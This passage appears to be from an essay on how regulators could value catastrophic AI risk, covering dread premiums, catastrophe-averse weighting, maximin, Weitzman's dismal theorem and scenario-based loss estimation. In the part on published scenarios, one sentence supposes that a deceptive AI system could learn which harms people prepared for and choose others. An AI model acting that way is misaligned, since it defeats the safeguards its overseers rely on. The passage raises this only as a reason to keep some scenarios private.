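Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that Sunstein ignores how much people's worldviews shape their perceptions of risk. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, add that this is true of experts too, and that a commitment to democracy rules out dismissing public fears as faulty reasoning. If values influence which facts people believe, an official can't simply subtract the errors from public fears and count the rest. Nor does an expert on pathogens have special knowledge of what kind of society people want.

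Surveys can sometimes separate people's values from their factual mistakes by asking them to assume the facts. Kahan cites a survey in which 87% of those who opposed more gun control said it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection even if gun control greatly reduced crime. Their objection did not depend on any mistakes they made about crime. Researchers could do the same for AI by telling people to assume that company-run and independent testing would prevent equally many deaths, then asking whether they still minded which one the government chose.

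A value that passes this test may still be a bad one. Kahan gives the example of a patient who fears catching HIV from a surgeon but calmly accepts much larger risks from the operation. He suspects that some of this fear expresses condemnation of groups the patient associates with AIDS. Kahan concedes that emotions can be unreasonable, so someone has to judge whether a dread is reasonable, even when many people share it.

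Sunstein is well supported on the death count, which public feeling cannot change, but Slovic and Kahan are also well supported on consent and control, which people may care about even after hearing the correct count. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a similar division between citizens and specialists. Assemblies would say how much risk is acceptable, set limits on emergency powers in advance, and review afterward whether officials kept to them. Specialists would diagnose what went wrong in a technical incident.

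This division works best where the specialists have good numbers. Sunstein could show that people were wrong about strokes and tornadoes because somebody had counted the deaths. Nobody has a count for AI catastrophes, so an official who wants to dismiss the public's fear as a factual error would first have to show which expert estimate is correct.

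## The view that large losses deserve extra weight

People who object to AI because nobody asked for their consent are objecting to how the risk came about. Another argument for extra weight depends only on the size of the loss. If 10,000 deaths in one disaster are worse than 10,000 deaths one at a time, an agency should give the disaster more weight even if nobody is afraid of it.

### What makes one risk more catastrophic than another

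The idea that a disaster is worse because it is bigger is too vague to use in a calculation, since a bigger disaster usually also has more expected deaths. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) avoid this problem by comparing only risks with the same expected number of deaths. They call one risk more catastrophic than another if its deaths are a mean-preserving spread of the other's, which means that some probability is moved from middling outcomes toward both fewer and more deaths while the average stays the same. In the region of one million people, the 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is a mean-preserving spread of the 100 certain deaths.

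In symbols, a risk with D deaths is more catastrophic than a risk with D′ deaths if

E[f(D)] ≤ E[f(D′)] for every concave function f

Here E means the average over all outcomes. A concave function has a curve that bends downward, so spreading outcomes apart lowers the function's average. Catastrophe aversion then means preferring the less spread-out risk, and catastrophe acceptance means preferring the more spread-out one.

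Rheinberger and Treich give the example of the US President and Vice President, who do not fly together. Suppose any flight has a 1% chance of crashing. If they share a plane, there is a 1% chance that both die, and otherwise neither does. If they take separate planes, the chance of losing both falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of losing exactly one is 1.98%. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 either way. Sharing a plane is more catastrophic, so a catastrophe-averse planner separates them, even though this nearly doubles the chance that at least one of them dies.

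Some pairs of risks can't be ranked this way. Suppose one hazard has equal chances of killing nobody or 200 people, and another has a 99% chance of killing 90 people and a 1% chance of killing 1,090. Both average 100 deaths, but neither is a spread of the other, because the first has the lower minimum and the second has the higher maximum. Two catastrophe-averse people could disagree about which is worse. An agency choosing between a rule against frequent AI accidents and a rule against rare AI disasters would therefore need to decide how averse to catastrophe it was.

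### A formula for the extra weight

The usual way to set the degree of aversion is to raise the number of deaths, d, to a power, g, and average the result over all outcomes:

harm score = E[d^g]

The formula raises the number of deaths in an event to the power g. If g is 1, every death counts the same. If g is above 1, each further death in the same event adds more to the score than the one before, so the formula is catastrophe-averse. If g is below 1, each further death adds less, so the formula is catastrophe-accepting. Some European regulators use a similar exponent to set limits on industrial accidents.

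For the region's two hazards, the scores with g = 1.2 are

100^1.2 ≈ 251 and 0.01 × 10,000^1.2 ≈ 631

so the rare disaster is worse. With g = 0.8, they are

100^0.8 ≈ 40 and 0.01 × 10,000^0.8 ≈ 16

and the certain deaths are worse.

With g = 1.2, a score of 631 is equivalent to about 215 certain deaths. An agency using that exponent would remove the 1% chance of 10,000 deaths before it saved 200 people who were certain to die, although on average it would save only half as many. Even an exponent of about 1.04 would count the 10,000 deaths in the imaginary AI disaster as 15,000, which was enough for the rule to break even.

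### Sunstein's three problems

Sunstein gives the best-known argument for extra weight in a 2007 thought experiment, which Rheinberger and Treich discuss. He describes three environmental problems that the government could eliminate, each with 200 expected deaths. The table lists each problem's score under the formula.

| Problem | g = 0.8 | g = 1 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people are certain to die | 69 | 200 | 577 |
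| A 50% chance that 400 people die | 60 | 200 | 663 |
| A one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die | 4 | 200 | 9,146 |

Sunstein would deal with the threat to 200 million people first. That is about two-thirds of the US population, and he thinks losing them would be much more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200. He also worries that officials would put this threat last, because people tend to ignore very unlikely disasters.

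Sunstein (2006) makes two separate arguments for precaution in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. The first is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. Correcting that mistake only requires multiplying correctly, which gives 200 expected deaths for each problem and no reason to prefer one. The second is that the loss to society grows faster than the number of deaths, and Sunstein needs this claim to put the largest disaster first.

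### Why harm might grow faster than the death toll

The most concrete reason to give large losses extra weight is that very large disasters break the institutions that help people cope with smaller ones. After a disaster that kills 200 people, hospitals treat the injured, insurers pay the families and courts decide who was to blame. If two-thirds of the population died, there might be no working hospitals, insurers or courts, and many survivors would die for lack of food or medicine. Rheinberger and Treich, drawing on the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, similarly argue that courts would probably not be operating after a large asteroid strike, so nobody should rely on them to manage that risk.

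The harm from economic damage can also grow faster than the damage itself, because a dollar matters more to people who have less. In one example from *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) measure the well-being that people get from consumption C as −1/C. If normal consumption is 1, a disaster that destroys a quarter of it lowers well-being from −1 to −1.33, and one that destroys half lowers it from −1 to −2. The second disaster destroys twice as much consumption but does three times the harm.

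Economists who model climate catastrophes usually give large losses extra weight by treating society as a single cautious person who dislikes large losses of income. But this reasoning doesn't apply to deaths, because someone who dies loses the same life whether or not thousands of others die that day. The survivors may not become poorer either. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, note that the 1918 flu killed 4% to 5% of the people of Europe and the United States but had little effect on what survivors consumed.

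The loss of all later generations is a reason to give extinction enormous weight, but it is distinct from catastrophe aversion. With g = 1.2, a disaster that kills all 8 billion people has a harm score only about 1.5% higher than one that kills 7.9 billion, because the score depends on the death toll alone. For someone who values future generations, the difference is vast, because 100 million survivors could rebuild. That person counts more losses from extinction, but may be neutral about whether deaths are bunched together.

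Estimates of the cost of extinction often mix the two ideas. In a 2004 book, Posner valued preventing extinction in the year 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. He chose that high VSL to reflect the horror of extinction, so the estimate includes a premium for the kind of disaster but no value for the lives of people born later. Some, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think the figure is far too small.

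### Why a government might not want extra weight

The most common objection is moral. If a death counts for more when many others die at the same time, a government will sometimes let more people die separately to save fewer people who would have died together. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, takes this objection seriously but thinks it applies to only one kind of aversion.

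Linnerooth-Buyer imagines 1,000 people facing one of three risks, each with one expected death. In the first, each person has a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. In the second, there is a 1-in-10 chance that everyone faces a 1-in-100 risk, and otherwise nobody is in danger. In the third, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies. People might prefer the separate risks because they dislike large death tolls, and the moral objection applies to that reason. They might instead dislike having a single event decide everyone's fate, with no one able to influence their own. She finds this second reason easier to defend. It fits AI well, since nobody knows whether the most advanced systems will prove dangerous, and if they do, almost everyone will be exposed. But it is an objection about control, and would be just as reasonable in a group of ten.

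Sometimes people have good reason to want deaths bunched together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly, choosing among four aircraft, one of which has a fatal defect. If each takes a different plane, one will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they all take the same plane, there is a 75% chance that everyone lives and a 25% chance that everyone dies. Each person's chance of survival is 75% either way. Schelling thought they should fly together, and that society should encourage them to. Most surveys that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed also found people to be catastrophe-accepting.

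Extended from a family to the whole world, Schelling's argument implies that a 50% chance of killing everyone is better than the certain death of half of humanity, because the expected number of deaths is the same and nobody would be left grieving. Most people would probably still choose the certain loss. Catastrophe aversion would explain that choice, but so would concern for future generations, and a regulator can't tell from the choice alone which one motivates people.

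### Sharing risk equally and avoiding catastrophe

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that avoiding catastrophes can conflict with treating people fairly. Suppose a hazard threatens two people, Ann and Ben, with one expected death between them. If Ben bears all the risk, he dies and Ann survives. If Ann and Ben each have an independent 50% risk, there is a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does. Sharing the risk equally makes it possible for both to die, so an official who is averse to catastrophe has a reason to put all the risk on Ben.

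Keeney assumed that people's risks are independent, which isn't true of AI catastrophes, where one engineered virus could threaten everyone. But a similar tension can arise if governments build refuges where a few thousand people would probably survive. The refuges would lower the worst possible death toll while giving those people much better odds than everyone else.

Social welfare functions, the formulas economists use to combine the well-being of everyone affected by a policy, show how hard it is to avoid the conflict. Rheinberger and Treich compare several of them using a coin toss that decides who survives, where being alive is worth 1 and being dead is worth 0. With Ann and Ben as the two people, the cases are:

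- Shared fate: both live on heads, and both die on tails.
- Opposite fates: only Ann lives on heads, and only Ben lives on tails.
- Fixed fates: Ann lives and Ben dies, however the coin lands.

All three have one expected death, and shared fate is the most catastrophic. The table shows their scores under four formulas, where higher is better.

| Formula | Shared fate | Opposite fates | Fixed fates |
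|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prioritarian, applied to each person's chances | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Prioritarian, applied to what happens to each person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of total well-being | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

A utilitarian function adds up everyone's well-being and averages the total over heads and tails. A prioritarian function gives extra weight to people who are worse off, here by taking the square root of each person's well-being before adding. Applied to each person's chances, the prioritarian function gives √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41 when Ann and Ben each have a 50% chance of surviving, but only √1 + √0 = 1 when Ann is certain to survive and Ben is certain to die. It therefore favors equal risks, but its score doesn't depend on whether Ann and Ben die together. Applied to what actually happens to each person, it gives all three cases the same score.

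Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, explain this indifference to bunching. The utilitarian function, both kinds of prioritarian function and ordinary cost-benefit analysis all calculate a separate value for each person and add up the values, so whether Ben dies alone or along with Ann can't affect the result. An analyst who wants catastrophe aversion has to apply a concave function, such as the square root, to the total instead, as in the last row of the table. Adler and colleagues prove that this works if everyone has the same wealth. But the last row gives the same score to opposite and fixed fates, so it doesn't reflect the fact that Ben never had a chance when fates were fixed. None of the formulas the paper examines satisfies both catastrophe aversion and a preference for equal risks.

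Taking the square root of the total can also lead a government to overrule everyone affected. Suppose the coin in the shared-fate case is slightly biased, so that Ann and Ben each have a 51% chance of living. Both would choose that over a 50% chance with opposite fates. But its score is 0.51 × √2 ≈ 0.72, compared with 1 for opposite fates, so a government using this formula would choose opposite fates. Economists call this a violation of the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option, society should too. If society needs at least one of them to survive, losing both causes a further harm, which an official could count directly.

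### Several catastrophes at once

Governments have to decide about AI while also facing pandemics, nuclear war and other possible disasters. Martin and Pindyck show that comparing the costs and benefits of preventing each disaster separately can lead to the wrong decisions when prevention is very expensive.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve a country's consumption at some future date unless the country prevents them. Well-being is again −1/C, and the country gives up a share of its consumption, both now and at that date, to fund prevention. If only one catastrophe threatened, preventing it would be worth 33% of consumption. When both threaten, preventing one is worth 40%, because a loss hurts more when the country is already poorer. Preventing both is worth 60%, which is less than twice the value of preventing one.

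Now suppose that preventing either one costs 35%. Each project passes its own cost-benefit test, because 40% is more than 35%. But once the country has paid for one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of what remains, less than the 35% it costs. Total well-being is −5 if the country does nothing, −4.62 if it prevents one catastrophe and −4.73 if it prevents both, so it should prevent only one.

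For larger sets of catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck measure benefits and costs as proportional changes in well-being. If B is the benefit of preventing a catastrophe and K is the cost, the country should choose the set with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

Benefits add up, while costs multiply. In one of their examples, the largest catastrophe has B = 1 and K = 0.5, and two smaller ones each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. Suppose the largest is an AI catastrophe and the others are a pandemic and a nuclear war. The labels are imaginary, but the numbers are Martin and Pindyck's:

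- Preventing only the AI catastrophe gives 2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33.
- Preventing all three gives 3.2 ÷ 2.34 ≈ 1.37.
- Preventing only the pandemic and the nuclear war gives 2.2 ÷ 1.56 ≈ 1.41.

If the country could prevent only one of the three catastrophes, it should choose the AI catastrophe. If it can prevent more than one, it should prevent the other two and not the AI catastrophe.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the method to rough estimates for seven threats, including a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism and climate change, but not AI. In their main calculation, preventing all seven is worth 34% of consumption, less than the 46% total of their separate values. Each project's benefits exceed its costs when considered alone, but the best set of projects leaves out climate change and earthquakes. If people are more averse to losing consumption, the best set includes climate change and leaves out bioterrorism,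 storms and earthquakes. In their 2019 paper, which allows for disasters that kill people, preventing major pandemics is worth more than 10% of consumption, partly because of the background risk of economic disasters.

Hardly any of this affects an inexpensive AI rule. The hypothetical rule costs $300 million a year, about one part in 100,000 of US GDP, which is too little to change what a dollar is worth to anyone. This does matter for spending on the scale Jones considers, up to 15.8% of GDP. A country that already spent 10% of its income on preventing pandemics would have less left, so each further sacrifice would hurt more, and an AI program that would be worthwhile by itself might no longer be.

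The threats also overlap. Martin and Pindyck point out that a policy against nuclear terrorism may also prevent bioterrorism, and that analysts can treat the two as one catastrophe. Better vaccines and monitoring for new pathogens would protect people from natural pandemics and from viruses designed with AI. If one agency credited the whole benefit to AI policy and another credited it to pandemic policy, they would count the same lives twice.

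Their result about background risk probably reverses for extinction. In their model, other disasters make prevention more valuable because those disasters leave survivors poorer. But a nuclear war that killed everyone would leave no survivors, so the chance of one happening first would make preventing a later AI catastrophe less valuable.

### When the knock-on harms are already in the total

Most of the reasons for extra weight are already covered if an analyst's estimate of expected harm includes everything that would follow from an AI disaster, including deaths after hospitals collapse, lost income and grief, plus whatever value the country places on future generations. The President and Vice President fly separately because losing both would leave the country without either leader. Once the analyst has counted that harm, there is no reason to separate two ordinary passengers. The same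 applies to Sunstein's 200 million deaths, if they are so bad because the society around them would collapse. Counting grief may even reduce the weight on deaths that happen together, as it does for Schelling's family.

Analysts can also use knock-on harms to check an exponent. With g = 1.2, a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is as bad as 215 certain deaths. With g = 1, the analyst would reach that figure only by expecting about 11,500 further deaths from each such disaster. If the evidence supports that many, the agency should add them to the total and leave g at 1. If it supports only 2,000, knock-on harms don't account for most of the extra weight.

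One remaining reason to give large losses extra weight is a preference that deaths not happen together, even when nothing else differs. Some people sincerely hold this preference, but its defenders have to explain why a government should impose it on people like Ann and Ben, who would both rather take the shared risk. Martin and Pindyck's result also still holds, since it depends on how much a country can afford, but it applies only to very expensive programs and can be a reason against AI spending as well as for it.

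A more practical argument is that nobody can estimate the knock-on harms of an AI catastrophe, so extra weight could stand in for them. This is reasonable as a stopgap, but the number of deaths is a poor guide to how much weight to add. In Posner's (2008) comparison, the flooding of New Orleans killed about 1/250 as many people as the Indian Ocean tsunami and still caused enormous losses. A cyberattack that used AI to shut down a country's power grid for a month might likewise kill few people at first but do great damage, and an exponent applied to those deaths would leave out most of that damage.

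## The view that unknown probabilities call for precaution

An agency that gives large losses extra weight must still multiply the weighted loss by a probability. Some writers think nobody has a usable probability for an AI catastrophe, and that officials should therefore guard against the worst outcomes. Their argument depends on the danger's unknownness, meaning that it is new and poorly understood, so it applies even if the public feels no dread.

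### Danger without odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Sunstein (2024) applies the distinction to AI in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. He asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing one of these figures.

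Insurers can price house fires because many houses burn every year, but no AI system has caused a catastrophe, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a probability. Engineers can use what they know about steel to estimate the chance that a new kind of bridge will fail, but researchers have no such agreed theory of how an AI system might come to pursue ends its developers didn't intend. The estimates that experts do give differ widely.

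Many economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices imply one. In the case of the imaginary AI rule, preventing a disaster that kills 10,000 people is worth $100 billion at $10 million a life, so an agency that accepts a cost of $300 million a year acts as if the rule lowers the yearly chance of disaster by at least 3 in 1,000. Sunstein agrees that choices imply probabilities, but points out that the same is true of his two Labradors when they avoid cars and strangers, so an implied probability may have no evidence behind it.

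He also thinks complete ignorance of the odds is rare. More often, officials know that a probability lies between two limits, and they can check whether a rule would pay for itself across the whole range. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the agency should adopt it. The AI rule is harder to judge because its benefits might be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion a year, and its $300 million cost falls inside that range.

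An old shortcut is to treat all possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favor any of them. Sunstein calls this arbitrary. For AI, the result depends on how an analyst divides up the outcomes. Listing catastrophe and no catastrophe gives a 50% chance of catastrophe, but splitting catastrophe into misuse and loss of control raises it to 67% on the same evidence.

### Paying to keep a choice open

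If officials expect to learn more soon, they may not have to settle the probability now. Sunstein's article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) borrows the idea of an option from finance, where investors pay for the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. He argues that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should be willing to pay for the ability to prevent it later. Economists call the value of that ability "option value."

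Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, which nobody can recall afterward. If the model is safe, publishing it is worth $1 billion. If it is dangerous, publishing it does $8 billion of damage. With a 10% chance of danger, publishing now is worth on average

0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $8 billion = $100 million

so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Now suppose that a year of testing would show whether the model is safe, and that the delay would use up $200 million of the benefits. After the year, the developer publishes a safe model and holds back a dangerous one, which is worth

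0.9 × $800 million + 0.1 × $0 = $720 million

Waiting is therefore worth $620 million more than publishing at once. The agency doesn't have to trust the 10% figure, because with the other figures unchanged, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 2.4%. But waiting helps only if the year of tests provides useful information. If the tests revealed nothing and the developer published anyway, the delay would turn an expected gain of $100 million into an expected loss of $80 million.

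Option value doesn't always favor caution about a technology, because regulation can also have effects that are hard to undo. A company can't recover what it spent on compliance, and nobody can bring back a patient who died waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to find. "Waiting" can also mean waiting to regulate. Sunstein quotes White House guidance, in effect until 2023, that let agencies defer a decision while they gathered data but warned that delay has costs too. An agency that delays an AI rule keeps its own options open, but developers may meanwhile eliminate some options for everyone else.

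### When maximin is tempting

Sunstein's catastrophic-harm precautionary principle comes in several strengths. Under the milder forms, officials should take the expected harm of unlikely disasters seriously, or give large losses extra weight. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* adds that politicians tend to put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they leave office. Under the strongest form, which applies to Knightian uncertainty, where probabilities are unknown, officials should follow maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

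The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the appeal of precaution with two offers. With the first, you either receive $100 or get shot, and with the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you would be foolish to take the first offer for an extra $50.

Gardiner builds on John Rawls, who thought maximin made sense when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and would find the worst outcome of the other options almost impossible to accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. As Sunstein notes, this requirement depends on some judgment of probability, because an official who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has judged it very unlikely.

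Economists often object that maximin assumes people are infinitely risk-averse. They argue that nobody would choose a life that was sure to be bad over a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life and a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible one. Sunstein thinks this objection fails because it assumes the chooser knows the probabilities, and maximin is meant for cases where they are unknown. He also considers the objection that the rule is trivial. If people care little about what they give up, they should obviously avoid the catastrophe, but disputes over regulation are seldom about precautions that cost almost nothing.

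The losses from caution are also hard to judge. The philosopher Jon Elster argued in 1983 for applying maximin to nuclear power, assuming the alternatives were about as good, and Gardiner thought it could reasonably apply to genetically modified crops. Sunstein considers both examples badly out of date. Psychologists most often compare AI with these same two technologies, which is a reason for care before applying maximin to AI.

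### When eliminating the worst case goes wrong

Sunstein names three situations in which a regulator should hesitate to eliminate the worst case. The first is when doing so imposes heavy costs and risks. He imagines a society facing up to 1,000 hazards that might be catastrophic, none with a known probability, and up to 1,000 others that are very bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. A society that followed maximin might spend all its resources on the first group and have nothing left to prevent the very likely harms in the second.

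The second is when precaution gives up large benefits, which he calls potential "miracles". Strict rules on genetically modified food might remove a remote danger but also deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. The third is when the precaution creates uncertain dangers of its own, so an agency avoids one worst case but risks another.

Sunstein concludes that regulators can do a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. They can compare how much worse one option's worst case is with how much they would lose by avoiding that option. Suppose one option might turn out as well as 10 or as badly as −5, while another might reach 15 or fall to −6. Maximin favors the first because its worst case is less bad. But if −6 is only trivially worse than −5 and 15 is much better than 10, the second is the sensible choice. If −6 means that people die and −5 means that they don't, the first is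 the sensible choice. This method works only if officials can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, and Sunstein admits that they sometimes can't.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman raised a similar worry while still using probabilities. He proved that under certain conditions the expected loss from a poorly understood danger is infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem.

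He begins by arguing that experience teaches little about extremes. Someone with records of a thousand ordinary years can describe an ordinary year well, but has to guess how far outcomes might stray beyond anything on record. Allowing for error in that guess makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be if the true spread were known. The result is a fat tail, which means that probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse.

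The next step is to measure how bad the extremes are. If people get well-being of −1/C from consumption C, and normal consumption is 1, a fall to a tenth of normal takes well-being from −1 to −10, and a fall to a hundredth takes it to −100. Well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The last step is to multiply each level of well-being by its probability. In the invented figures below, the probability shrinks a hundredfold with each row in one case and tenfold in the other.

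| Consumption falls to | Well-being | Fast-shrinking probability | Probability × well-being | Slow-shrinking probability | Probability × well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | −10 | 1 in 100 | −0.1 | 1 in 100 | −0.1 |
| 1/100 | −100 | 1 in 10,000 | −0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | −0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | −1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | −0.1 |

The total levels off at about −0.11 if the probabilities shrink fast, but if they shrink slowly, each further row adds another −0.1 and the total falls without limit. A cost-benefit analysis would then justify almost any sacrifice to make the disaster less likely.

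Weitzman did not want governments to spend without limit on precaution. To get a finite answer, he capped the loss, using something like the value of a statistical life for the whole of civilization. The answer then depends heavily on that value, for which he gave no precise figure. Writing about climate change, he averaged 22 studies and estimated a roughly 5% chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C. He called such estimates "unbelievably crude".

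Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a fat tail alone is not enough. He assumed that the probability of very low consumption is proportional to c^k, so that a small k means a fatter tail, and he used α for how strongly people dislike losses. The expected loss is finite only if

k + 2 > α

The loss is finite with k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, and infinite with k = 1 and α = 3.5. In the table above, α is 2, and k is 1 for the fast-shrinking probabilities and 0 for the slow-shrinking ones. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends on two numbers that nobody knows precisely, and a small change in either can turn an infinite loss into a modest one.

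Nordhaus also rejected the idea that well-being has no floor. If that were true, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 100 billion billion. He thought it more realistic to treat the loss of nearly everything as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. The economist Antony Millner later also identified the theorem's formula for well-being as its weak point.

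Nordhaus found that records of ancient climates put an upper limit on warming, and that past collapses in consumption were not extreme enough to produce an infinite loss. This part of his reply doesn't apply to AI, which has no ancient record, but his objection about the floor does. Suppose an analyst caps the loss from extinction at $10 million for each of 340 million Americans, or $3.4 quadrillion. The benefits of the $300 million AI rule would then equal its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by about 1 in 11 million. The loss is finite, but no analyst could measure whether a rule had an effect that small.

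Nordhaus suggested repeating an analysis with rarer and larger catastrophes to see whether the recommendation changes, and an AI regulator could do the same. For example, builders who plan only for the worst earthquake expected in a century might keep houses 100 meters from a fault. If planning for rarer and larger earthquakes hardly changes that distance, the extremes can be ignored. If the distance grows to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, the planner has no stable answer and should say so. But extremes matter only if a policy can do something about them. If no defense could stop the largest asteroids, they give no reason to choose one defense over another.

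Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the particular mathematics of his proof. The basic idea holds despite Nordhaus's criticism, because an analyst who considers only the likelier outcomes of an open-ended danger may still leave out most of the expected loss.

### Estimating harms nobody has seen

Knight's uncertainty assumes that people can list what might go wrong. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think AI doesn't meet this assumption, because many of its possible harms have not occurred to anyone. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. They propose a routine for identifying harms in the third group and estimating how likely and how costly they are.

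The model comes from terrorism insurance. Under its insurance program, the US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive material over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, and the instructions specify the street corner and wind direction. Insurers can estimate losses from a scenario that specific, but could hardly do so for "a terrorist attack".

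In the version for AI, an agency or institute writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including the points at which someone could have prevented it. A separate group of underwriters, who price insurance, then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency adds the result to its estimates for events that have already occurred, publishes the story and the numbers, and starts on another story. The total is an ordinary expected-harm estimate, with each event's yearly frequency in place of its probability.

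Carpenter and colleagues show that an analyst who skips this exercise underestimates the expected annual loss from a given catastrophe by (1 − π) × frequency × damage on average, where π is the probability that she would have thought of it anyway. Suppose underwriters expect an AI-caused power failure once in 200 years and put the damage at $50 billion, for an expected loss of $250 million a year. If the analyst has a 20% chance of thinking of it without the exercise, her estimate is too low by an average of $200 million a year.

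Separating writers from underwriters is meant to restrain fear as well as complacency. A vivid story makes a catastrophe feel likely, but an underwriter who did not help write it can still judge it nearly impossible. Carpenter and colleagues concede that if the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, the process may lead officials to ban something harmless. They expect this to be more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to offset an exaggerated one.

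No one has yet shown that the method produces accurate numbers for AI. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors about damage average out to zero, which a skeptic would doubt, and no catastrophe has occurred to check their estimates against. The terrorism exercise is also a limited precedent, because insurers in it mainly estimate losses, while the most disputed number for AI is the probability of catastrophe. Underwriters might provide a probability if asked, but it could be as meaningless as the odds implied by Sunstein's dogs.

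The scenarios may be more useful than the numbers, since they can show where a safeguard would have stopped the chain of events. But criminals can read published scenarios, and a deceptive AI system might avoid the harmful acts people had prepared for and choose others. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private.

### Worst cases on both sides

A ban on more capable AI models would meet all three of Sunstein's conditions for hesitation. It would be expensive, it would give up possible cures and economic growth, and it might move development to countries with weaker safeguards, creating a new danger of unknown probability. The worst case under a ban could be that a less careful developer abroad builds the system the ban was meant to prevent, or that a pandemic kills hundreds of millions of people whom an AI-designed vaccine could have saved.

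If the worst plausible outcome is extinction with or without a ban, maximin gives no reason to prefer either option, even if extinction is much more likely under one of them. Sunstein notes that when two options have similar downsides, it can be reasonable to pick the one with the better upside. Someone who thinks extinction is possible either way could use that advice to argue for building AI faster.

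Defenders of precaution can answer that the risks of allowing advanced AI and the risks of restricting it are not equal. Extinction is permanent, whereas a cure delayed by ten years still arrives. Humanity has also survived natural pandemics for hundreds of thousands of years, so the worst case without advanced AI looks less credible than the worst case with it. This is a good reply, but its second point is a judgment about probability, as is any claim that a ban would or wouldn't drive development abroad. The argument for precaution started from the premise that nobody had such probabilities.

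Precaution gives a clearer answer when it is cheap. The imaginary rule on testing and theft costs each American about 88 cents a year and gives up almost none of AI's benefits. It might even slow reckless developers elsewhere by making the most powerful models harder to steal. The rule comes close to meeting Rawls's conditions, and an official could support it without knowing whether it lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 10,000 or by 1 in 100. The official still needs some test of which threats are realistic, because a thousand such rules against a thousand speculative dangers would cost $300 billion a year. Precaution also gives a fairly clear answer when a step is irreversible and a short delay would reveal a lot, as in the example of the published weights.

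The case for precaution is least clear for a long and costly pause. Jones could calculate what safety was worth only because he assumed a probability of extinction, and anyone defending a pause needs a similar assumption. Suppose that pausing AI development for a year would delay a cure and lead to 100,000 American deaths. Counting only Americans alive today, the pause would on average prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 3,400. Officials should therefore support the pause if they believe the reduction is 1 in 1,000 but oppose it if they believe it is 1 in 10,000.

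Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of catastrophe is unknown and it would be unwise to wait and learn, and he names AI as an example. He writes that such measures "will enable us to sleep better at night", and he accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions. But the 100,000 people in the example would die because of those precautions, and better sleep is relief from fear, which Adler would count as a benefit and weigh against those deaths.

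## Do people value avoiding dreaded and mass deaths more?

Sunstein's readiness to risk too many precautions would be easier to accept if most people thought a death in an AI catastrophe was worse than a death from a disease that a delayed drug could have cured. People who want a dread premium, or extra weight for large losses, often assume that the public thinks this way. Economists and psychologists have tested this assumption since the early 1980s, mostly by asking people to choose between risks. People do seem to value preventing a cancer death somewhat more than preventing a sudden accidental death, but apparently because of the illness that precedes it. In most surveys about mass deaths, people answer the opposite of how supporters of extra weight expect.

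### Britain's doubled value for cancer deaths

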